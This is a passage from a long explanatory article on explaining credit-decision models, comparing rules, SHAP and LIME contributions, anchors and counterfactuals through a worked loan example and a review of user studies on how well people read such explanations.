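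The result is a warning to a lender that uses a small tree to explain a more complex model. It is much less relevant to a lender that uses the tree itself to make decisions, because an applicant who moves to another branch gets that branch's answer.

### What carries over to lists, sets and contribution lists

Rawshan and colleagues tested neither decision lists nor decision sets. Their results probably apply best to lists, because a list with one condition per rule is a tree in which at least one branch at every step leads straight to an answer. The reader of either starts at the top and has to remember the order. Sets could be easier to remember, since a reader who forgets one rule can still use another. But the forgotten rule could have been the one that applied, and the reader still has to remember the default label and the tie-break. The researchers note that lists and sets may have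 their own difficulties and shortcuts, which their model does not cover.

The weights also differ from the contributions in A's table. A's contributions are easier to use for A's case because they need no multiplication. But contributions change from one applicant to the next, so readers can't memorise them as they can a fixed set of weights.

The same team's other 2026 study, *CoAX*, tested this kind of local contribution. Its 335 participants predicted a model's answers about income, wine quality or types of forest. Some saw signed contributions, some unsigned importance scores and some no explanation. In each of two sessions, people practised on ten cases with feedback and then took tests with and without the explanation in view.

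| Correct predictions | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions in view | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Unsigned importance in view | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| After practice with signed contributions | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| After practice with unsigned importance | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No explanation at any point | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Signed contributions were very effective while people could see them. However, people saw the contributions for the same case they were predicting, so they could often find the answer by checking which side had the longer bars. *Evaluating Explainable AI* avoided this problem by testing people on different cases. The forest study may have had the highest score because it used SHAP, whose contributions add up exactly to the model's output, while the other two used LIME, which only approximates it.

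When they could no longer see the contributions, people who had practised with them on the forest data did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. According to the paper's summary, practice with either format led to significantly better predictions afterwards. In the detailed tests, however, the improvement was significant in only one of six comparisons, for people who had practised with unsigned importance on the wine data. Signed contributions helped people read off the model's answer, but there is little evidence that they taught people how the model works.

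### How signs change the reader's strategy

Unsigned importance was less effective than signed contributions even when the explanation was in view, and interviews with 20 students suggest why. Everyone with signed contributions ended up comparing the longest bars for each answer first and looking at the smaller ones only if the result was close.

Students who saw unsigned scores had to work out for themselves which answer each feature favoured. Some remembered the direction each feature had pushed earlier answers, gave the scores those signs and added them up. Others picked out the features with the highest scores and tried to recall cases with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the features' values. One decided that if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, the wine was Type 1. This was a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value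 and can be high for either answer. Some students became confused and stopped using the explanation.

Someone who didn't know the outcome could tell from an unsigned version of A's table that debt mattered most, but not whether it counted towards refusal or approval. Adding signs and a clear label for each direction makes the model's answer much easier to guess.

The researchers then used a cognitive model to infer which strategies the 335 participants had used. Among those shown unsigned scores, 37% to 39% seemed to add them up using signs they remembered, depending on the dataset. Between 22% and 35% seemed to ignore the explanation, and only 3% to 7% seemed to rely on patterns in the scores alone. Across all groups, the answers of about 14% of participants fit random guessing better than any strategy. These shares depend on how well the cognitive model can identify strategies from people's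 answers, because the researchers didn't ask participants how they had reasoned.

An experiment that gives one group rules and the other unsigned feature importance would probably make feature contributions look worse than they are.

### Showing people the change itself

Rules and contributions leave the reader to work out what would change the answer, while a counterfactual explanation gives an example. A point counterfactual gives one new set of values, such as "the lender would have approved the loan with debt at 35% of income". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as "with debt between 30% and 38% of income". The range has the same form as a condition in a rule, and a reader can use it without matching an exact value.

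*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds with SHAP importance scores and with no explanation. Its 236 participants worked with a model that predicts house prices, so the task was to estimate a number rather than choose a class. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

In the first part, people saw a house, the model's prediction and, in all but one group, an explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the group with interval counterfactuals did significantly better than the group with no explanation. In the second part, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. No group did significantly better than another in this part, although everyone in the explanation groups had already seen 20 explanations.

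Röber and colleagues' tests don't support their claim that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior for understanding the model. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, even in the first part. Estimating a true price with the prediction in view also depends on how sensibly a person uses the prediction, which doesn't require knowing how the model produced it. Predicting the model's output tests understanding more directly, and explanations made no clear difference on that task.

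In the last part, people chose whether to make each estimate themselves or leave it to the model. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model more often than those with no explanation, but only when all the features of the house were visible. The researchers treat this as a sign of trust, but it could also have been a good choice, since people's own estimates tended to be less accurate than the model's. Nobody had to change a house's features to reach a target price, so the experiment didn't test the task that counterfactuals seem to suit best.

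## Which format is true to the model

An explanation can mislead a reader in three ways. It can be false, for example if a rule names a feature the model never uses. It can be true but leave out something the reader then guesses wrongly. Or it can be true of one applicant, but the reader applies it to another. Exact feature contributions are seldom false, but readers easily draw wrong conclusions from them. Rules are harder to misread, so their correctness matters more.

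### Applicant B's missed payment

Applicant B has high debt and a missed payment, like A, but also has a new job. The loan model refuses both of them, and SHAP gives these contributions:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Missed payment | +0.29 | +0.08 |
| Job | −0.08 (settled) | +0.08 (new) |
| Answer after clearing the missed payment | Approve | Refuse |

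B's exact contributions are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to 5/8, the same total as A's. The missed payment counts towards refusal in both columns. If A clears it, the model approves the loan, but if B clears it, the model still refuses because of the new job. To get the loan, B needs either lower debt or both a clean payment record and a settled job.

SHAP gives B's missed payment a positive number because it averages over orders. The missed payment raises the refusal rate in the three orders where the payment record comes before the job, and adds nothing in the other three. B's job is new, so only the second result matters to B, but the table shows the average of both. A reader also can't tell from the table that 0.29 is enough to reverse a refusal and 0.08 is not.

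*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) criticises SHAP by a logical standard. Roughly, a feature matters if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the model's answer. For A, the only such set is high debt and a missed payment, so A's table should give the settled job zero instead of −0.08. For B there are two sets, debt with the payment and debt with the job, so all three features matter. B's table therefore meets the standard, even though B is the person likely to fix the wrong thing.

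### Two runs of LIME, two explanations

LIME has a further problem that exact SHAP values don't have. It fits its formula to a random sample of invented applicants, so two runs can give the same applicant different numbers. The table shows what happens to A's explanation if the sample misses one of the eight combinations:

| Combinations in the sample | High debt | Missed payment | Settled job |
|---|---|---|---|
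| All eight | 0.78 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| All except B's | 0.82 | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| All except high debt, clean record, new job | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.08 |

The weight of the settled job is more than three times as large in the second row as in the third, although A and the model are the same in both. LIME would soon draw every combination of three yes/no features, but with 20 features any practical sample misses most combinations. A larger sample does make the weights steadier.

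*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that different methods often give very different explanations of the same prediction. It also cites work showing that a developer can exploit these differences to build models whose explanations always look harmless.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. SHAP compares an applicant with the average, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood measures the effect of small changes. For B, a very narrow neighbourhood gives a weight near 1 to debt and near 0 to the other two features. These weights correctly suggest that clearing the missed payment won't help by itself, but they don't show that a clean record and a settled job together would help. A lender that publishes either list should say what the numbers measure.

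### What the impossibility results prove

B's problem extends beyond the loan model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about methods that meet two requirements. The first is completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It requires the contributions to add up to the model's output minus its average output. The second is linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of separate one-feature parts, each feature's contribution depends only on its own part. SHAP meets both requirements, but LIME fails completeness.

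A model that uses only income shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose an applicant who earns $30,000 has a 50% chance of refusal, and the average over all applicants is 30%. By completeness, the contribution of income is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Suppose the lender then changes the model only for people who earn over $40,000, refusing many more of them and raising the average to 70%. The applicant's contribution becomes −0.2, although the model treats everyone with a similar income as before. Two models can also respond in opposite directions to a small pay rise and still give the applicant the same contribution, as long as their averages match.

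Someone who sees only the contributions cannot tell those two models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any test that uses the contributions to detect some behaviour of the model, such as whether a pay rise lowers the chance of refusal:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out in any model that lacks it. A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of one half, and no test based on the contributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

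The theorem requires that the feature can take more than a few values around the applicant's own, and that some of the data behind the average lies outside that range. The lender's model must also come from a class flexible enough to include functions made of several straight pieces. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for a linear model contributions show the effect of a change exactly. The theorem doesn't cover the loan model, because its features are yes/no, although B's table fails in a similar way.

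The theorem also concerns the worst case. It shows that contributions would mislead a reader about some models in the class, but not necessarily about a given lender's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on real data, including five tabular datasets, one about credit approval. They checked whether a reader could tell from the contributions which way to move a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because it uses only nearby cases, but it also failed often.

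They advise deciding what the reader needs to know and then querying the model directly. For B, the lender can easily run the application again without the missed payment and see that the answer is still "refuse".

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result about ranking correlated features. Two models can be almost equally accurate but rank two such features in opposite orders. If a lender switches between these models, a ranking that is faithful to each will change. An applicant might learn that debt mattered more than income, then learn the reverse after the lender retrains an equally good model. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of the models. The only alternative is to leave the two features unranked. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

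Günther and colleagues extend the criticism to rules. They call an explanation informative if it rules out enough of the models the reader thought possible that those remaining are less able, as a group, to fit random labels. If the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, neither SHAP values nor an anchor with precision below 100% is informative. A deep enough tree can make tiny exceptions for any list of other applicants without changing A's contributions or the anchor's precision. If the reader knows that the tree is shallow, both kinds of explanation become informative.

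The loan example shows how much this background knowledge matters. Three yes/no features allow 256 approve-or-refuse models, and 128 of them refuse A. A's anchor, "if debt is high and there is a missed payment, refuse", also covers B, which leaves 64 possible models. If all combinations of the features are equally common, A's three SHAP values fit only one of the 128, the lender's actual model. The contributions are then enough to identify the whole model in this example, though nobody reading a refusal letter would work it out.

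Defenders of contributions can reply that the proofs cover much stranger models than a lender is likely to use. Bilodeau and colleagues found their tasks easier on tables than on images, and suggest that models learned from tables can be quite simple. Defenders can also say that SHAP was designed to divide the gap between an applicant and the average, which it does correctly for B. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* mentions another suggestion, that subject experts should check SHAP's results.

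These replies may satisfy a data scientist who knows the model, but B is likely to read "+0.08" as something to fix and has no expert to ask. A guarantee from the developer, as Günther and colleagues suggest, could help more. The developer could guarantee, for example, that the model is simple or that the explanation barely changes for similar applicants.

### How the anchor search works

Anchors avoid B's problem, but they fix the model's answer only "almost" always. Ribeiro and colleagues require that

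P(f(z) = f(x) | z meets the rule) ≥ τ

Here x is the case to be explained, f is the model, and z is a random case that meets the rule's conditions. The value of τ is set to 0.95.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For applicant A, with all combinations equally common, it goes like this:

| Rule for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 37.5% | 100% |
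| High debt | 75% | 50% |
| Missed payment | 50% | 50% |
| Settled job | 25% | 50% |
| High debt and settled job | 50% | 25% |
| High debt and missed payment | 100% | 25% |

High debt is the best single condition, and adding the missed payment raises the precision above 95%. The actual program keeps the ten best candidates in each round, so that one poor choice doesn't ruin the search. It then returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass.

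With a real model, the program can't calculate precision exactly, so it estimates it from samples. To save time, it takes more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It accepts a rule only when it is confident that the precision is high enough:

P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05, so an anchor comes with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases it covers get the same answer.

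This guarantee holds only for the kind of cases the program samples. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the anchor's features fixed and take the rest of the row from real records. Suppose 96% of the lender's applicants with high debt also have a missed payment or a new job. "If debt is high, refuse" then has a precision of 96% and passes, although its precision would be only 75% if all combinations were equally common. An applicant with high debt, a clean record and a settled job would read this anchor and wrongly expect a refusal. LIME has the same weakness because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, the two methods invent cases in closely related ways.

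The method works well on records like those it samples from. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated readers who applied explanations to new cases from three datasets, with three kinds of model for each. Predictions made with anchors matched the model's for 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases the anchors covered. Predictions made with LIME's formulas, which were applied to every case, matched for 66% to 81%. But the average anchor covered few cases, only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted re-arrest.

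Cases near the model's boundary can need very long anchors. In one example, the model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including ones on his country, race, age and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

### Checking anchors with a solver

Sampling can miss exceptions, but a logical solver can search for them systematically. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translated boosted-tree models into logical formulas and used a solver to check whether any possible case met an anchor's conditions but received a different prediction. They also checked LIME by treating its selected features as a rule. When an anchor failed, they repaired it so that it held without exception, and removed any conditions it didn't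 need.

| Dataset | Anchors with an exception | LIME rules with an exception | Average conditions, anchor | Average conditions, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest, North Carolina | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On four of the five datasets, most anchors had at least one exception. In a small example about animals, the anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, so reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The last two columns show how much longer an exact rule is. A typical anchor for the German credit data has about two conditions, while a rule with no exceptions needs nine.

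The test is harsh, though, because it counts a single exception as a failure, even if no real person has that combination of features. An anchor with 95% precision is allowed exceptions, so the results disprove the idea that an anchor fixes the answer whatever the other features are, but not that its precision is 95%.

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how common the exceptions are by estimating the share of all possible cases in which an anchor holds. They used small neural networks with weights of 1 or −1, which are easy to translate into logic. The anchor method's precision estimates averaged over 99%. The share estimated by counting was lower by an average of 13 percentage points on the Lending Club data, 25 on the re-arrest data and 34 on the income data. When the researchers counted only cases that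 shared at least half of the remaining features with the original case, the gaps were 8, 21 and 20 points.

These counts treat every combination as equally likely, so part of the gap, but not all of it, comes from the choice of cases. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested the program on the training data and on evenly spread cases, and found that its anchors weren't precise and short in either setting. Many also included features that the tree hadn't used to reach its decision.

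Such a condition can leave the precision intact and still be false as a reason for the model's answer. *A Sea of Words* (2022) found the same fault in anchors for text, where the word "indie" appeared in four anchors although the model ignored it. A version of the method that checks every possible anchor provably avoids this fault, so the search is what causes it. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), fewer than 20% of anchors on every dataset tested passed a check that they were sufficient for the model's answer.

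*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* found in its tests that anchors can also contradict each other, which Ribeiro and colleagues had thought unlikely. A lender that sends applicants anchors could check each one with a solver, if its model is small enough to translate into logic. Otherwise the lender should state each anchor's precision and the group of applicants that figure refers to, as in "of last year's applicants with high debt and a missed payment, the model refused 97%".

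### Decision sets that imitate a model

A decision set can also serve as a global surrogate if a program learns the rules from the model's predictions instead of from real outcomes. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents such a method, MUSE, which followed a 2017 method called BETA. MUSE arranges its rules in two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as smokers who don't exercise, and inner rules describe the model's predictions within that group. The reader can choose which features define the groups. MUSE favors rules that agree with the model, cover many cases, overlap little and have few conditions. In the experiments, it could use at most 20 rules.

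The main test used a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from health records. For a given number of rules, MUSE and ordinary decision sets were the most faithful to the network, ahead of Bayesian Rule Lists and a version of LIME that produces rules. With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80%, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions to do as well. Even with ten conditions per rule, which is a lot to read, MUSE disagreed with the network on about one patient in five.

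The researchers also tested readers, who answered five questions each about what the explanation implied for certain patients:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian Rule List | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, with groups chosen to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The first three rows come from 33 people. If the groups were equal in size, each group gave 55 answers, and adjacent rows differ by only about three answers. The differences in time are larger and agree with the earlier Stanford study. The last row comes from a separate group of 11 people. Another 12 people compared MUSE with LIME, and all preferred MUSE for questions of this kind.

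However, the researchers marked the answers against the explanation, not the neural network. A reader could get every question right and still be wrong about the network wherever the rules misdescribe it. The study is evidence that people can read these rules, but it doesn't test whether what they learn about the model is true.

### High fidelity with the wrong features

Rudin's example of race and re-arrest, in which a close surrogate names a feature the model ignores, has a counterpart in lending. Suppose the lender's records also show whether an applicant is overdrawn, and that for 95% of applicants this matches the payment record: those who missed a payment are overdrawn and the others aren't. The loan model doesn't use the overdraft. A program that imitates it might still produce this set:

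- If debt is high and the applicant is overdrawn, refuse.
- If debt is high and the job is new, refuse.
- Default: approve.

The set can disagree with the model only about applicants with high debt and a settled job, who make up a quarter of the total. Among them, it is wrong for the 5% whose overdraft doesn't match their payment record. If these mismatches are equally common in every group, the fidelity is 98.75%. If A is overdrawn, the set correctly gives "refuse". A may then pay off the overdraft and apply again, but the model will still refuse A because of the missed payment.

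The lender can detect the problem by testing invented applicants whose overdrafts are unrelated to their payment records. Fidelity then falls to 87.5%. A fidelity figure should therefore come with a description of the cases used to measure it, just as an anchor's precision should. Even a perfect score on real applicants wouldn't prove that the rules use the same features as the model, because if two features always occur together in the data, swapping one for the other doesn't change the score. Explanations with high fidelity have misled even expert readers about what a model relies on.

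### When the rules are the model

Rudin's solution closes this gap by using the readable model itself to make decisions, so the overdraft can't appear in the rules unless it affects the decision.

This prevents false explanations, but readers can still draw wrong conclusions from true ones, as with the missed-payment rule in the loan list. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* argues that even readable models still need explaining. Finding a minimal set of facts that guarantees a decision list's answer is NP-hard, so people can't be expected to do it by hand for a long list. They can do it by hand for a decision set if rules for different classes never conflict and no rule has a redundant condition, but common rule-learning programs don't ensure either. Huang and Marques-Silva add that an explanation has to be short to be useful, since otherwise the lender could give the whole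 application form as the explanation. Software can find these minimal sets, and because it analyses the model that made the decision, its answer can be exact.

The main objection to Rudin's solution is still the possible loss of accuracy. Nori and colleagues' additive model supports her, since it was about as accurate as boosted trees on the income data. But pretrained networks now outperform boosted trees in Qu and colleagues' 2026 rankings, so a readable model that only matches boosted trees may be less accurate than these networks. The size of that gap on credit applications is unknown.

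Suppose a readable model is one percentage point less accurate. Out of 100,000 applications, it would get about 1,000 more wrong. If the lender instead keeps the complex model and publishes a surrogate with 90% fidelity, 10,000 applicants will get rules that contradict their actual result. The lender can find those applicants by comparing the two models' answers, and can explain their decisions in another way. This comparison misses someone like A with the overdraft, because the surrogate gives the same answer as the complex model but for the wrong reason.

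## How many features and rules a person can use

Advice to keep explanations short often rests on the limits of working memory, which keeps things in mind while we use them. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and in 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the number at about four. These figures may not justify a fixed limit for designers, such as seven rules in a list or four rows in a table.

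But both figures concern things a person has to remember. Applicant A can look back at any row of the refusal letter, so A may need to remember very little from one row to the next. Someone adding up ten contributions needs to remember a running total, and someone working down a decision list needs to remember their place. The limits matter more once the explanation is out of sight, which is when Rawshan and colleagues' participants became less accurate with rules.

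The size of an item also varies. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Each abbreviation is one cognitive chunk, but only for a reader who has heard of the agency. Researchers have to test people with the explanation in front of them to find out how long it can be.

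### What extra lines and new concepts cost

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and timed them as they used decision sets. The rules were about invented aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Recipe rules matched foods to an alien's situation, and clinical rules matched drugs to its symptoms. For example, one recipe rule recommended dairy or vegetables if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm.

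Everyone did three tasks. In the simulation task, they chose a food or drug that fitted the rules. In the verification task, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted. In the counterfactual task, they said whether the result of that check would change if one fact about the alien were different.

The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time. For each version, one experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5). Another varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5), which here meant combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules. The last varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times). The table gives the estimated effect on the time people took to answer correctly:

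| Change | Extra seconds, clinical | Extra seconds, recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more cognitive chunk | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Counterfactual task instead of simulation (size experiment) | 21.0 | 13.7 |

Extra chunks added a statistically significant amount of response time in both versions, but repetition did not in either. Extra lines and terms had a significant effect only in the clinical version. (This is based on the p-values in the article's table; its text has the recipe version instead.) Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one chunk to five added about 24.

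Each chunk added about six times as much time as each line partly because of how the task was designed. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments, that participants needed every chunk to find the answer. They could skip most of the extra lines, because the facts about the alien appeared three times however long the set was, and the conditions were in blue. So it took roughly one second to scan past a line and six seconds to work something out. A decision list might take longer per line than these sets did, because its reader has to check every rule above the one that applies.

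An earlier study by the same group suggests that scanning time also varies. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people for the verification task alone. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later experiments, and accuracy fell slightly as the sets grew. A new chunk added more time than a new line in both studies, but the number of seconds clearly depends on the task and materials.

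In the 2019 experiments, no kind of complexity clearly lowered accuracy. This may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder questions took longer instead of producing more errors. In their pilot studies, people with a time limit guessed as time ran out, and accuracy was much lower. A caseworker with ten rules to apply and a queue of files could therefore make mistakes that these participants avoided by slowing down. Participants also made more errors on the counterfactual task than on the simulation task, so a rule set short enough for checking a decision may still be too long for an applicant who wants to change the outcome.

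The experiments provide less evidence about the number of conditions in a rule. The extra terms were all in the recommendations, which could be as long as "vegetables and grains or spices", whereas a loan rule ends in "approve" or "refuse". We therefore can't estimate from them how much harder a third or fourth condition makes a rule to use, although many programs that learn decision sets try to limit the number of conditions.

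The score designed by Lakkaraju and colleagues discourages repeated terms by penalising overlap. Lage and colleagues suggest that developers should worry less about repeated terms and more about length and new concepts. This advice is reasonable for reading time, but it doesn't deal with overlapping rules that conflict.

### Naming a new concept

People answered more slowly when the set defined a recurring combination once and then referred to it by name, although the researchers had expected this to make them faster. In the 2018 study, for example, "windy" stood for "checking the news or coughing". In the 2019 experiments, people answered 13 seconds faster in the clinical version and 8 seconds faster in the recipe version when the set wrote the combination out each time.

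The lender could make the same mistake by defining a "stretched" applicant as one with high debt and a missed payment, then writing "if stretched, refuse". The plain rule, "if debt is high and a payment was missed, refuse", takes one line instead of two. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions make a set harder to scan, or that people prefer to find the answer in one long line.

The design probably made names look less useful than they can be. Each name appeared only twice after its definition, so it saved little reading, and no participant had seen it before. CIA helps with the nine letters because the reader already knows it. A bank's own staff might benefit from a term they use every day, but an applicant who reads one letter from the bank has no time to get used to a new term. Lage and colleagues recommend testing familiar concepts next.

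### The people who failed the practice questions

Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis, with 52 to 70 in each experiment. Of the rest, 527 (59% of all recruits) failed the practice, which required correct answers to all three questions, one for each task. Everyone who failed the first set got a second. The researchers removed the other six people for taking more than five minutes over a question.

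Some of the excluded participants were probably rushing to collect their $3. But Lage and colleagues also think the tasks were hard for laypeople, because they had designed them for experts. Most of the people who remained had at least a bachelor's degree. The results therefore apply to people who could already handle this kind of logic, and don't show how many rules the other 59% could have used. The alien rules were harder than the loan rules, since they mixed "and" with "or" and needed a separate dictionary of foods or drugs. Even so, a lender shouldn't assume from these experiments that ten rules are fine for the public.

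### Two features or eight

Fewer features also helped people use a model that weights its features. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. They showed people models that predicted house prices from either two features or eight, with the workings either visible or hidden. The models were otherwise functionally identical. As expected, people who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output.

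However, people who saw the model's workings were no better at following its prediction when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting for its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

Predicting a model's output and catching its errors are separate skills, and an explanation can improve one while harming the other. A caseworker who reviews refusals needs to catch errors. If a typing mistake puts an applicant's debt at 400% of income, a caseworker busy with a column of weights may not question the figure. Looking through the file before opening the explanation might help.

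The 2026 experiment on rules and weights found no such benefit from shorter explanations. Rawshan and colleagues gave participants either three or six non-zero weights, or a tree either two or three questions deep. Length had no significant effect on how well people predicted the model's answer or changed it.

The study does not show that length is harmless. Its 340 participants were spread over twelve combinations of dataset, format and length, which left about 28 people per group, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The longer tree also required at most one more comparison per case. People shown six weights could look at the largest and ignore the rest, as many students in the interviews did. The researchers' simulated readers also used fewer features when the simulation penalized time more heavily.

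The tasks also differed. A reader choosing between two types of wine needs only the sign of the total, which a few large weights often determine. A reader predicting a house price needs the total itself, so every weight they ignore adds to the error. A lending decision is closer to the wine task, while a credit score or an interest rate is closer to the house price task.

Rawshan and colleagues also kept fidelity equal across the explanations, so the longer ones did not describe the model more accurately, which is the usual reason for using them.

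Simulations in *CoAX* suggest that extra features can help. The researchers fitted their cognitive model to people who saw five features, then ran it with one to nine. As features were added, the simulated readers' predictions got worse without an explanation, declined less with unsigned importance scores, and improved with signed contributions.

That improvement follows partly from how the model works. A simulated reader shown signed contributions adds up all of them, while the real participants mostly compared the longest bars. In the earlier interviews, people who saw no explanation also focused on a few of the five features. One assumed that vinegar taint had something to do with wine quality and ignored the other features. The researchers present the simulations as hypotheses to test on people, so the results don't justify a nine-row table.

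### When longer rules seem more convincing

A reader can understand how to use a short rule and still not believe it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) calls a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is easy to apply, but it leaves out the animal's size, tusks and big ears. A longer rule that included them might be more convincing, even if it picked out the same animals.

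To test this, they showed online workers 158 pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The rules in a pair differed in length but mostly had similar precision and coverage. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

The workers gave 1,002 judgements. The table shows how strongly their preference was correlated with length, where 0 means no relation and a positive number means that they favoured longer rules:

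| Subject of the rules | Correlation with length | Correlation after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Films | −0.01 | Not reported |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities and had no clear preference for the other two subjects. The last column comes from a second experiment on a possible cause, that people misread the "and" between conditions. In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. A reader who takes "and" this way in a rule thinks that each extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases rather than fewer.

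Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore added screening questions in which one rule had conditions that couldn't both be true. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for rules about cities but remained for those about mushrooms, so misreading "and" can explain only part of the preference.

The share of workers who failed the entry test rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, even though the platform had rated these workers highly for accuracy and the rules included the word "simultaneously". This is worrying because decision lists, decision sets and anchors all depend on "and". Fürnkranz and colleagues cite research suggesting that "and" is clearer between whole statements than between categories. If so, "debt is high and a payment was missed" is safer than "applicants with high debt and missed payments".

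In another experiment, they printed each rule's precision and coverage beside it. One rule about bad films was right for 518 of the 995 films it covered, or 52%, and a longer one was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The second figure is much less reliable because it comes from so few films. But across 32 pairs of rules, people favoured rules with higher precision and ignored coverage. Longer rules tend to be more precise but cover fewer cases, so printing these figures could make people trust long rules too much.

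Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with a well-known error in judging probability. In one study, people read that Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The comparison with rules is imperfect because an extra condition can make a rule more precise, as adding high debt did for the missed-payment rule, while extra detail can't make a description of Linda more probable.

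Older studies also disagree about length. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Kononenko found in 1993 that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The experts preferred to see a weight for every feature, divided into those for and against the diagnosis, which is close to a full list of contributions. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models easier to understand on a subject they were expected to know, and smaller ones easier on contact lenses, which they knew less about. But Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence as models grew.

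Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Huysmans and colleagues tested whether people could use a model, while the students and the medical experts gave their impressions of one. Knowledge of the subject probably matters too, as the result for contact lenses suggests.

An explanation that is merely more convincing can harm an applicant. Adding "and the job is settled" to A's rule might make the rule seem more thorough, but the condition is redundant and wrongly suggests that the settled job counted against A. A lender that chose explanations by how readily people accepted them could end up adding such conditions.

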